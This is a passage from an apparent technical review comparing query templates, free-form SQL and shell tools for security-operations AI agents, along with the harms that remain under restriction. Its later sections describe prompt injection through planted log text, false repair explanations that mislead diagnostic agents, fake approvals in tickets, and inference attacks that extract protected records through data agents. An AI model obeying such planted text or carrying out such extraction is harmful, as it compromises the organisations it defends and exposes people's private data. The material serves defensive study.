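With the thin tools, the model could not write SQL but still had to do most of the work itself. In one task, it had to check whether a customer called Tammy Sanders had overdue rentals and list the films she still had to return. With a well-designed template, the model supplied her name and the database applied the rule for overdue rentals. With the thin tools, it had to look her up, fetch her rentals in a separate call and work out which ones were late. A model writing SQL could combine those steps in one query. The average score on this task was 1.0 with the templates, 0.861 with SQL and 0.334 with the thin tools.

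The thin tools beat SQL on seven of the 17 tasks, including recommending popular family films. They did worst on questions about overdue rentals and stock, where the answer depends on a business rule or on data from several tables.

An engineer could easily make the same mistake in a security operations center. A tool that returns a user's logins for a given account number is narrow and safe, but the agent still has to find the account number and decide which logins are unusual. A better template would accept the username and return only logins from countries where that user had never logged in before.

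### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The main weakness, which Bogliolo acknowledges, is that the templates were developed and tested on the same 17 tasks. For example, one task asks for a film's rating, length and number of available copies. The film_stock tool returns all three, so the model could answer with a single call, although a stock tool has no obvious need to return the rating or length. The results therefore show how well templates work for questions an engineer has anticipated, but provide little evidence about unexpected ones.

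The scoring also differed between the designs. For the templates and the thin tools, the program checked some of the model's tool calls as well as its answer, but it scored free-form SQL on the answer alone. This difference could have raised or lowered the scores. The three repetitions add little evidence, because Bogliolo used settings that make a model give nearly the same response each time.

The four models Bogliolo tested all date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a single workstation. Bogliolo tested no frontier models and accepts that they may close part of the gap. A larger database could widen it again, since the layout of several hundred tables may not fit into a model's instructions as easily as that of six.

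### Stronger models gain less

*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested templates on log queries with somewhat stronger models. When a cloud service fails at Microsoft, engineers follow a written troubleshooting guide. The guides contain query templates, 27 lines long on average, which the engineer copies and fills in with details from the incident report. The StepFly agent follows these guides. In one version, software extracted the templates beforehand, and the model supplied only the values. In the other, the model wrote out each query itself. A run succeeded if the agent took the correct steps and reached the correct diagnosis.

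| Model | Success when it wrote the queries | Success when it filled in templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| Grok-3 | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.8% | 84.4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini gained more than 10 percentage points from templates, while GPT-4.1 gained 2.5, about as much as its results varied between repeated experiments. All four models are now old, and a current leading model might gain nothing on this task.

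The models that wrote their own queries could still read the reviewed query in the guide. They made mistakes when rewriting it, such as leaving out conditions or mishandling special characters. The experiment therefore compares filling in a template with copying one out, and a model with no example to copy would probably have done worse. The guides for both versions also included what to look for, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent needs a query that nobody has written.

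A language model extracted the templates from the guides correctly in 251 of 258 attempts. An organisation that already has such guides could therefore produce most of its templates automatically, which weakens the objection that templates take too much work to write.

### SQL, a shell and grep

In January 2026 Braintrust, with help from Vercel, compared three agents on questions about GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code). A typical simple question was how many open issues mention "security". One agent wrote SQL, another used a shell to search the same data stored as files, and the third had only tools for searching and reading those files. In the first round, the SQL agent answered 100% of questions correctly, the shell agent 52.7% and the agent with file tools 63.0%. The shell agent took 401 seconds on average, and the SQL agent 45.

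The shell agent wrote sophisticated commands but was less accurate than the agent with only two kinds of file tool. Flaws in the test caused some of this gap. Commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out because the shell software was slow at checking 68,000 files, and the agent hadn't been told how the files were organised. Five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and the scoring sometimes penalised the shell agent for valid results missing from the reference answers. There was also an error in loading the data. The gap narrowed significantly after the two companies fixed these problems, so the 52.7% understates how accurate a shell agent can be.

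Braintrust then gave one agent both a shell and a database. This agent often checked the result of an SQL query by searching the files with grep. It consistently reached 100% accuracy but used about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone, which occasionally made mistakes.

Grep alone would be a poor tool for many of these questions, because it can't group the lines it finds. To find which project had the most different people reporting problems, an agent would have to read the matching lines and count the names itself. In a SOC, grep works well for finding one user's failed logins, but not for finding which of 10,000 users had the most. An agent restricted to grep therefore also needs queries that count and rank. It could use grep to check the results of those queries, as the combined agent did. But the combined agent wrote its own SQL, so its score doesn't measure the accuracy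 of templates used with grep.

### Free-form queries on security logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tested models that investigate attacks with free-form SQL. The logs, stored in 57 tables, come from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud account. Each of the 589 test questions describes one alert and asks for a detail connected with another, such as the identifier of an account the attacker used. The agent must discover the table layout itself and has up to 25 turns. It scores 1 for a correct answer and less for finding only some of the evidence leading to it.

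Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. The top two models were released in late 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Wu and colleagues found that models whose queries ran successfully more often also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.86. They didn't test fixed queries, but the result is some support for using them, since an engineer can make sure in advance that a fixed query runs. However, stronger models are probably better at both writing SQL and interpreting evidence, which would produce the same correlation.

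The researchers also tested agents with less data to search. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.459 with only the alerts, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. The questions were built from the alert data, so removing the raw logs mostly removed distractions. An operator could make an agent look more accurate by restricting it to alerts, but the agent would miss any activity that the detection software had missed.

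Newer models did much better on another set of security logs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 questions from a public training exercise for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. The agents wrote their own Splunk searches and also had a shell and a few outside lookup services. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

Some models had probably seen the answers in training, because the exercise has been public since 2017. Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points from the questions alone, with no tools. Fable 5 earned only 14.6% that way, so most of its score probably came from searching the logs. The researchers also made 23 of the 31 questions easier by supplying the answers to earlier ones.

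A leading model therefore seems to need little help writing searches for questions like these. Weaker models might benefit more from templates, since GLM 4.7 Flash scored only 38.4% when writing its own searches. Running more searches didn't make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with 4,450 tool calls, while Fable 5 made 309. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek's spending limit, its score rose by less than one percentage point.

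Reconstructing a whole intrusion is harder than answering questions about one. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), 11 models investigated attacks based on published reports of real intrusions. On average, they collected enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attackers' actions that were detectable in the logs.

### Helping a model write valid queries

In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, 88% of a model's queries ran unchanged when the model had syntax rules and examples. Without them, nearly all the queries needed some correction. The rules and examples also made the queries more like those that analysts had written. On BLEU, a measure of overlapping text that runs from 0 to 1, the best unaided model scored 0.149 and the full system scored 0.384.

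It is less clear that valid queries led to better decisions. With the evidence from these queries, Gemma-3n's accuracy in classifying incidents rose from 73.2% to 84.8%, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 78.3%. The paper reports a rise from 78.3% to 90.0%, but this compares GPT-4o-mini without the evidence to a combination of both models with it. The researchers also didn't test whether evidence from unconstrained queries would have been just as useful.

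The syntax rules also provide little security, because they are only part of the model's instructions.

### The effect of fixed steps

Restricted agents often also follow a fixed series of steps, which can improve accuracy regardless of the tools. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of organizing agents, with the same tools and the same limits on tool calls and turns. In the simpler design, one agent handled the whole alert. In the other, one agent chose the right procedure for the alert, others gathered evidence, and a final agent weighed the evidence and wrote the verdict.

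Dividing the work raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real cases or raises false alarms. Giving a single agent tools made a smaller difference, raising its F1 score from 0.61 to 0.66. However, the divided design used 5.7 times as many tokens as the single agent with tools and took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

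Some of the gain may have come from the written procedures. They included specific tests, such as whether a user had logged in from two places more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time. An operator could give the same procedures to an agent with open access.

The *StepFly* results also suggest that fixed steps can matter more than templates. With GPT-4.1, an ordinary agent that wrote its own queries succeeded in 71.3% of runs. Making the agent follow the guide's steps in order and storing its results better raised this to 91.9%. Adding templates then raised it by only 2.5 percentage points. With GPT-4.1-mini, those first two changes added 12.5 points and the templates added 10.6.

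Purpose-built tools can still help a fairly strong model a lot. *CortexCTI* (2026), an unrelated system with a similar name, answers questions about known attackers and their methods. With seven purpose-built tools, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.832, compared with 0.609 when it searched the raw files using the same loop and step limit. But the system also reorganised the data and came with instructions for three kinds of analysis. It ran on mini-swe-agent, so the model could probably still run other shell commands. The gain is therefore evidence that better tools and better-organised data help, but not that removing the shell would.

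### No direct comparison on security alerts

No published study appears to have compared reviewed templates with open SQL and shell access using the same model and the same security alerts. The closest is Li and colleagues' comparison of SherAgent with a company's earlier system, but templates were not the only difference between the two systems.

The earlier system's failures show how templates might help. In the case of the malicious script disguised as a text document, that system's queries returned every field in the log, and the model overlooked the command that had renamed the file. SherAgent's templates left out unnecessary fields. Templates alone wouldn't fix every cause of failure, though. Li and colleagues examined nearly 200 of the earlier system's failures and found other causes, including misjudged results and no good way to adjust a search that had found nothing.

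A direct comparison of fixed queries and open access could use ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Agents in this benchmark retrieve evidence from a SIEM and decide whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. Engineers would have to write the query templates before seeing the test alerts to avoid the weakness in Bogliolo's test.

### When restriction helps, costs nothing or hurts

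Restriction is most likely to improve accuracy when the model is small, the questions recur and the templates handle the difficult steps of combining tables and applying rules. It can also improve accuracy by reducing how much the model has to read. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that received logs directly, with no query tools. In one scenario, software condensed 1.2 million log lines to about 5,200. Condensed logs improved some models' results on every task but didn't help every model, so an operator should test condensing on the model they intend to use.

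Restricting an agent to predefined queries probably reduces accuracy only slightly when a strong model handles familiar questions that the templates cover. How often the templates cover a question depends on how many there are. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that a few hundred templates cover the vast majority of SQL queries, though a model may struggle to choose among so many.

Restricting an agent to predefined queries lowers its accuracy when the tools are as limited as Bogliolo's third set, or when the templates don't return the evidence it needs. If the templates cover only failed logins and network alerts, even the best model can't find an employee copying confidential files with a valid password. The loss of accuracy from a missing template therefore grows as models improve, because a better model could have done more with open access. An operator can estimate this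 loss before deployment by counting how many past investigations depended on a query that the list doesn't include.

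## Harm that remains possible through restricted queries

An agent restricted to reviewed, read-only queries can hardly change anything directly. The restriction does less to prevent disclosure and overload. It does very little to prevent a wrong verdict, because attackers can write misleading text into the logs that the approved queries return. The remaining risk also depends on the tool, so the table compares query templates, grep, and a guarded free-form query like the one Eilertsen and colleagues allowed in the Oslo experiment, which had to be a single SELECT statement on one database table.

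| Harm | Query templates | Guarded free-form query | grep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted changes | Prevent them if every template only reads | Prevents most, but needs a read-only login as well | Prevents them if the host builds the command |
| Disclosure | Limit it to chosen columns, though results can reveal more in combination | Can return any column of the table | Returns whole lines, including irrelevant parts |
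| Overload | Limit the cost of each query but not the number of queries | One query can be very expensive | A bad pattern can be slow or match almost everything |
| Wrong verdict | Do not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it, and returns the most text written by attackers |

### Unwanted changes

A template that only reads data can't delete a log, whatever values the model supplies, as long as the server binds those values. A guarded free-form query is a little riskier. A SELECT statement normally just reads data, but in PostgreSQL it can call a function that changes data. A filter that searches the query for words like DELETE will miss them inside the function. A login without write permission stops most such changes, so the filter shouldn't be the only protection.

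Allowing a command by name still lets the model pass it any option, so the host should build the grep command itself and take only the search pattern from the model.

Restricting an agent to predefined queries doesn't limit the changes that other programs make based on its verdicts. An operator can limit those changes by letting the agent choose only from a short list of responses.

### A closed list of response actions

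Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues tested a predefined list of actions in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Their model can propose blocking an internet address, stopping a program, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user account, or running a script that engineers have prepared, and it specifies the target. Separate software checks the target's format, fills in a command template and scans the finished command for forbidden programs and characters.

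The researchers sent 54 alerts from three simulated attacks through the system. A model with 14 billion parameters proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Actions proposed | Quality of the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 | All would have blocked the attacker's address, as intended |
| A command that gives the attacker remote control | 1 | Right action (stop the program), wrong target |
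| Misuse of a valid account | 4 | Wrong action (block an address instead of disabling the account) |

The total of 36 correct actions out of 41 proposed makes the model look more reliable than it was. All 36 were responses to the password guessing, where the log entries plainly showed the address to target. The other two attacks accounted for at least 28 of the alerts. The model proposed nothing for most of those, and the five actions it did propose were all wrong.

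Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their system contained both kinds of mistake before it sent any command. The experiment doesn't really test this, because they set the system to require human approval for every action and nobody approved any. None of the 41 commands would have run even without the closed list and the format check.

Without the approval step, the outcome would have depended on which of the two kinds of mistake the model made. For the remote-control attack, the model took its target from the wrong part of the alert, and the researchers say the format check would have rejected it. That is plausible, but the check only rejects targets of the wrong form, so the command would have passed if the model had chosen the process number of a healthy program.

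The restrictions would not have stopped the four commands in the third attack, because blocking an address is a permitted command and the address was valid. Blocking the attacker's address would probably have done little harm, but it would have left the stolen account usable from any other address.

A permitted action can also do serious damage when it hits the wrong target. Disabling the wrong user locks out an employee, and blocking the wrong address may cut off a customer or a branch office. The researchers note that an attacker might want to cause this kind of self-inflicted outage. Their system caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating one on the same target, which would slow a series of mistakes but not prevent the first. An operator could also keep a list of addresses and accounts that the agent may never touch.

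Checking a target's format doesn't show whether anyone authorised the action. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) compared several defences for agents that manage computer networks. They wrote 80 scenarios in which a ticket, alert, log or similar text contained a malicious instruction or a false claim of approval, and ran each with three small models. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 runs.

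Blocking the tool that changes network settings cut this to 5%, but the agents then couldn't make any of the changes the company really had approved. A better defence looked up each proposed change in a separate approval record and allowed it only if the device, the change and the time matched. It allowed every approved change and no unsafe action.

That perfect score partly follows from how the benchmark defines safety, because it counts a major change as safe only when the record shows approval for it. The design is still sensible, since it works like the task-by-task permissions in some systems and relies on a record that the attacker can't edit.

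### What the queries disclose

A template returns only the columns its author chose, while a guarded free-form query can return any column in the table. Grep returns each matching line in full, including text unrelated to the search. This is a particular problem when people type their passwords into the username field, because the passwords end up in the failed-login records that an agent looks for when investigating password guessing.

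Everything a query returns also goes to whoever runs the model. Eilertsen and colleagues used two models through outside companies' APIs, so the results of their log searches left their computers. Their logs came from a simulated network, but a real SOC would send its employees' and customers' data.

Koutidis and colleagues treat the model's provider as only partly trustworthy. Their software removes sensitive details from the log excerpt before the model receives it, and they ran the model on their own machine. They also filter personal data from the model's replies. If an outside provider ran the model, that filter would act too late to keep the data from the provider, but it could stop the data from spreading further.

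Templates that return only totals avoid much of this.

### What permitted queries reveal together

Queries that return only totals can still disclose facts about individuals. Computer scientists call this the inference problem and studied it long before language models existed, in databases that publish statistics but keep individual records secret. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of an engineering department with one female professor. Someone who asks for the total salary of all the professors, and then for the total salary of the men, can subtract the second from the first to get her salary.

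An obvious defence is to refuse queries that cover too few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this doesn't work. Their example is a database of 12 college employees that answers only queries covering between two and ten people. It also refuses very large groups, because an attacker could subtract one from the total for everybody. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses a direct query about her salary. But it answers these two:

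```
Total salary of the 5 women                            $90,000
Total salary of the 4 women who are not
  computer science professors                          $75,000
Difference: Dodd's salary                              $15,000
```

The description of the second group is what Denning and colleagues call a tracker. This one works only for Dodd, but they also found general trackers that work for anyone in the database. If the database has n records and refuses queries on fewer than k of them, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k records is a general tracker. In the example k is 2, so T needs between four and eight people, and the seven men qualify. An attacker can then calculate the total for any group C that is too small to query directly:

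```
total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)
```

The first two totals on the right count everyone outside C once and everyone in C twice, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The database would refuse a direct query for the total for all 12 people, but the attacker can get it by adding the men's total to the women's.

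Denning and colleagues concluded that almost every database of this kind has a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. Strict limits on group size would make the statistics useless without making the records secure.

Query templates that return only totals can still reveal what one person did. Suppose a company uses such templates to keep an agent from monitoring individual employees. One template counts a department's visits to a website, and another counts the visits by its staff who aren't managers. If the department has one manager, subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of times that manager visited.

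A template with an adjustable time range has a similar weakness. Someone could run it twice, moving the end of the range by a minute, and learn what happened in that minute. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which studies language models that answer questions from databases, lists small changes like this as one way to extract hidden data. It also describes attackers who hide what they are doing among many harmless queries.

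Recent agents can be used this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six agents that analyse databases. In one attack, a user asks a series of permitted questions whose answers together reveal a protected record. In another, the user states only a general goal and the agent plans the queries. The researchers tried both attacks on one open-source agent with several models:

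| Model | User asks each question | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 attempts, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance. The agents wrote their own queries, so the rates might be lower with templates.

Templates make the problem easier to control. Denning and Schlorer describe systems that determine in advance which statistics are safe to release. An engineer could check a handful of fixed templates for dangerous combinations, although every adjustable value adds more combinations to check. Nobody can check free-form SQL this way. A system can also log queries and refuse a new one that would complete a disclosure, or add random errors to its results. Random errors would be a problem in a SOC, where a single login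 may be the only evidence.

Inferring information about individuals from totals matters less in most alert investigations, because the agent can already read individual records. It matters when an operator has the queries return only totals to protect people's privacy.

### Costly queries and patterns

An engineer can measure how long a query template takes to run before an agent uses it. With a free-form query, a harmless-sounding request can require an enormous amount of computation. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million rows. The database may have to consider about 450 trillion pairs. Limiting the result to five rows may not help, because the database may have to build and sort all the pairs before returning the first five.

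LAMBDA, one of the agents tested, had no way to cancel a query once it had started. In one case it tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. When attacks of this kind succeeded, LAMBDA took on average 46.2 times as long as it did for an ordinary request.

In the Oslo experiment, a free-form query may use only one table, which prevents a query like LAMBDA's. A query could still compare a table with itself, as in the customer example, unless the filter forbids this too. A time limit is more dependable because it works whatever makes the query slow.

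Templates also don't prevent an agent from overloading a system with many queries that each take little compute. Wang and colleagues gave agents requests with many unpromising leads to follow. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used more than five times the usual time or number of tokens. This happened in 32% of attempts with GPT-5.2 and 20% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but never with Gemini 3 Flash. The Oslo workflow avoids the problem by allowing at most two rounds of queries.

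Search patterns can also take up too much computing time. Some pattern-matching software tries every way of dividing a piece of text among the repeated parts of a pattern. If the pattern is badly constructed, each extra character can double the number of ways, so one long line may occupy a processor for hours. Other software, including that in DuckDB, the database in the Oslo experiment, runs in time proportional to the length of the text. Choosing such software is safer than trying to recognise every bad pattern in advance.

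A search pattern that matches almost every line runs quickly, but its results fill the model's input unless the host limits them.

### Text that attackers write into logs

A reviewed query can still return untrustworthy records, because attackers choose some of what goes into the logs. They can put text intended for the model into the same request that carries the attack.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how well text planted in log entries can manipulate GPT-4o-mini. The model was given three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it, or recommending a response. The planted text took four forms: a direct command to ignore the model's instructions, a message claiming to come from somebody in authority, a false conclusion formatted like the surrounding data to look official, and text made to look like encoded data. Each combination of task and planted text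 was tested at four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks and contained the planted text.

An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign, recommended doing nothing, or wrote a summary that left out the attack or accepted the false conclusion. The table gives the success rate of whichever kind of planted text worked best in each condition:

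| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking the log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, and removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, and allowing only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Text that told the model to ignore its instructions never changed a classification. Claims of false authority worked best against classification, and imitating the format worked best against summaries when there was no defence. Text that merely looked encoded never worked on any task, which suggests that the model seldom failed to detect these attacks unless something misled it.

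Summaries were more vulnerable, probably because the model has to decide what is important enough to include. With no defence, the most successful kind of planted text made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. These summaries almost never labelled the entry benign, so a monitoring program that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

The model was limited to fixed answers but could still choose the wrong one, just as an agent with a closed list of actions can choose the wrong action.

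These results are a concern for the Oslo workflow, because its judge receives only the summary and couldn't detect that an attack was missing from it. Sending the judge the database totals along with the summary would be a simple improvement. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the fields that support any benign verdict.

The risk to the Oslo workflow could be higher or lower than these figures. Its summariser reads results from several queries at once, and one planted line may not be enough to explain away hundreds of failed logins, though an attacker could plant the same text in hundreds of lines. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and current models probably resist planted text better.

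### False explanations

An attacker can mislead an agent by planting text in the data it reads, without giving it an instruction. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and propose repairs. The attacker, who can reach the system only through its public website, sends faulty requests, and the website records the resulting errors along with some of the attacker's text. In that text, the attacker gives a plausible cause for the errors and suggests a repair that would weaken security, such as reverting a program to an old version with a known flaw. The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

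The researchers tested this attack on three applications with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran every combination five times, for 180 trials, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of them. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, but even with an agent design that added reasoning steps, it failed in 82.2% of trials. When the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard injection texts, none of them worked, and the agent often recognised them as malicious. The false explanations also got past three tools for detecting prompt injection, including ones from Microsoft and Meta.

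The agent would still have received the false explanation if it had been limited to a list of reviewed queries. In the researchers' detailed example, it used only narrow tools for reading measurements, logs and records of requests, and one of these tools returned the attacker's text.

Human approval may not be enough to prevent harm either. In the same example, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the attacker's explanation. This detail made the false diagnosis more convincing to anybody reviewing it.

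Filters have trouble with such text because it resembles ordinary technical advice. Koutidis and colleagues put a filter in front of their model that caught 189 of 200 malicious inputs, compared with 50 for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But they made the malicious inputs by disguising requests from public jailbreak tests as log entries, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch an entry that just gives a false reason for an error. The filter also raised the typical response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for approving logins.

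Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still accept some false evidence. Wang and colleagues gave agents a forged policy document that looked newer or more complete than the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer the attacker intended in 44% of attempts, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 28%.

An attacker can also mislead an agent without writing any text for it to read. The Oslo queries return at most five rows each, so an attacker who controls several machines could use some of them to set off many alerts and push the important address off the list. The agent might still call the alert malicious, but the analyst would start with the wrong machines.

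### Keeping the attacker's text away from the model

Pasquini and colleagues developed a defence that masks user-written text in logs before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the software sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application it can find, then searches the logs for the marker to identify the fields an outsider can write to. From then on, it replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User 12". The same name always gets the same label, so an agent can still see that one account had hundreds of failed logins. People can still read the original logs.

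None of the attacks succeeded with this defence, and the agents diagnosed faults about as well as before. The main weakness is that the software may miss a field during its initial search. In a SOC, the masking would also keep passwords typed into the username field from reaching the model's provider.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on SOC agents, which read similar logs. The defence would probably work less well there, because user input is seldom needed to find out why a server has failed but may be the main evidence in a security investigation. For example, the Oslo workflow searches for signs of suspicious uploads and webshells, and those signs may appear only in the web address the attacker requested.

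Query templates offer a compromise, because an engineer can choose columns that attackers can't write to. Three of the standard queries in the Oslo experiment return only addresses, totals and messages from the detection rules. The query for web pages, the free-form query and grep can all return text written by the attacker. Grep also found the failed logins, which were the best evidence in the paper's example, so removing grep would have made the agent safer but less accurate.

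An engineer could replace that search with a template that counts failed logins for each account and labels the accounts by number. For web requests, ordinary software could compare each address with known attack patterns and return only the name of any matching pattern. The model would never read the attacker's text, but it couldn't recognise an attack that matched none of the patterns.

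## Plans written by a model and playbooks written by people

An operator can review every query an agent may use without knowing which ones it will run on a given alert, in what order, or how many it will run before dismissing the alert. For human analysts, a playbook written by people often settles some of this in advance. An agent usually makes its own plan, and that plan can matter as much as the queries. In one test, five agents with the same fixed set of queries each dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from an attack. A sixth agent, which had the same queries but worked differently, dismissed 3.1%.

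### What a playbook fixes

*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which the standards body OASIS published in November 2023, defines a format for playbooks that both people and software can follow. A playbook has a start, at least one action and an end. Each step specifies the next one, and can specify a different one to follow if it fails. Some steps branch on a condition or repeat, and others start several tasks at once and wait for all of them to finish. The commands within an action run in the order listed. A command can be a query or script for a program to run, or an instruction to a person, such as "Disconnect the machines from the network".

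The format also records which person or system carries out each action, and a step can have an owner. Only the playbook's creator may issue a new version, and a digital signature lets a SOC check that nobody has altered the playbook since it was signed.

The standard has no special step for approvals, but an author can build one from a command that prompts a person for an answer and a step that branches on that answer. The standard also lets implementers decide when a step has succeeded, so a search that runs correctly and finds nothing could count as a success. One of the standard's examples looks up a suspicious address in the SIEM and then ends, with no guidance on what to conclude if the address isn't there.

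CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) gives US civilian agencies a common procedure for serious incidents. Its phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident work. Staff use a checklist to record each action they took and its date. Agencies should decide in advance who will coordinate the response and how to escalate a major incident. They should also establish what normal activity on their systems looks like so they can recognise departures from it.

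This playbook is for confirmed malicious activity that might amount to a major incident. It doesn't cover most triage, in which an analyst is still trying to find out whether an alert is real.

### How closely analysts follow playbooks

According to Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, most SOCs have playbooks, but these are often out of date or too general, so the analysts who triage alerts may use them less than intended. Kersten and colleagues also say that analysts have no clear framework for deciding what information to collect, citing *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of analysts' views on security alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend making the alarms easier to interpret, which they expect to improve analysts' decisions.

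Researchers who have worked inside SOCs describe something similar. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, who worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, report that decisions to close an alert there often depended on rules of thumb and undocumented experience (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, 2026). In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe how two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, building LLM tools with the analysts. The researchers started from static documents, including playbooks for finding an incident's root cause, and later added examples from their own fieldwork and from the analysts.

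Kersten and colleagues also tested whether more structure helps. With senior analysts at a Dutch SOC, they devised a process of 13 checks in four stages. The analyst considers whether the alert is relevant, reviews related alerts, examines the affected machine and its logs, and finally looks for evidence of the attack and checks whether it worked. The process sets out what to collect but leaves the verdict to the analyst.

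Five junior analysts used the process and five did not. Each judged 80 alerts, and the researchers scored the ones that a senior analyst had also judged. Analysts with the process correctly escalated 39 of the 44 alerts that needed escalation (88.6%), compared with 29 of 44 (65.9%) for the others. Each group correctly dismissed 53 of the remaining 56 alerts, so the process reduced missed attacks without adding false alarms.

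Analysts without the process typically dismissed an alert after a single check. One dismissed a connection to an attacker's control server because it had only 10 packets, below a threshold of 50. That threshold came from a different kind of attack, guessing passwords for remote logins.

The experiment was small. The analysts who used the process had also received extra training and joined the SOC in an earlier group, so the process may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't measure whether the process slowed the analysts down. Still, many junior analysts improvise too, so comparing an agent with an analyst who always follows a thorough playbook would be unrealistic.

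### Why reviewed queries don't guarantee a sound investigation

The argument that an operator has to control the plan as well as the queries has six steps:

1. A limit on a query holds whoever chooses the query. A template that returns five columns returns the same five to an analyst, a model or a manipulated model.
2. The verdict also depends on which queries the agent runs, in what order, and when it stops.
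3. A limit can forbid a query, but it can't make the agent run one.
4. An agent can therefore obey every limit and still dismiss a real attack, because it never ran the query that would have revealed it.
5. People write a playbook before the alert exists, so text in the logs can't change its steps. A model usually chooses its next query after reading results that an attacker may have influenced.
6. An attacker may therefore be able to steer a model away from the evidence without breaking any limit.

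The first four steps are hard to dispute if the host enforces the limits. The last two steps depend on what the model has read before it plans, so they apply less to plan-then-execute and to the first round of the Oslo workflow.

Playbooks also have weaknesses. If a playbook branches, data that an attacker controls may determine which of the prewritten branches the analyst takes. An attacker who obtains a copy can look for what the playbook fails to check, whereas a model's plan is harder to predict. If a playbook omits the decisive search, everyone who follows it will omit that search too.

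People don't necessarily write better plans than models. But an operator who has reviewed every query still needs some other check on how the agent combines them.

An invented case shows how a plan can fail. At 02:14, a SOC receives an alert about a login to the webmail account of an employee called Larsen from an unfamiliar address. Over the past hour, an attacker at that address has tried one common password on each of 300 accounts, and it worked only on Larsen's. The agent has four reviewed, read-only templates:

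| Template | What it would return | Did the agent run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins for an account | None for Larsen | Yes |
| Successful logins for an account | Larsen's usual logins and the new one | Yes |
| Other alerts about an account | None for Larsen | Yes |
| Failed logins from an address | 299 failures on 299 accounts | No |

The agent reasons that somebody guessing Larsen's password would have failed a few times first. It concludes that Larsen is probably travelling and dismisses the alert. All three queries are permitted and return accurate results, and the reasoning would be sensible if the attacker had concentrated on one account. The plan fails because the agent looks up only the account, not the address.

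A playbook that required a count of failed logins from the source address would have exposed this attack, but not one in which the attacker used a different address for each attempt. To find that kind of attack, the SOC would need a query that counts failures across all accounts.

### Five agents with the same queries

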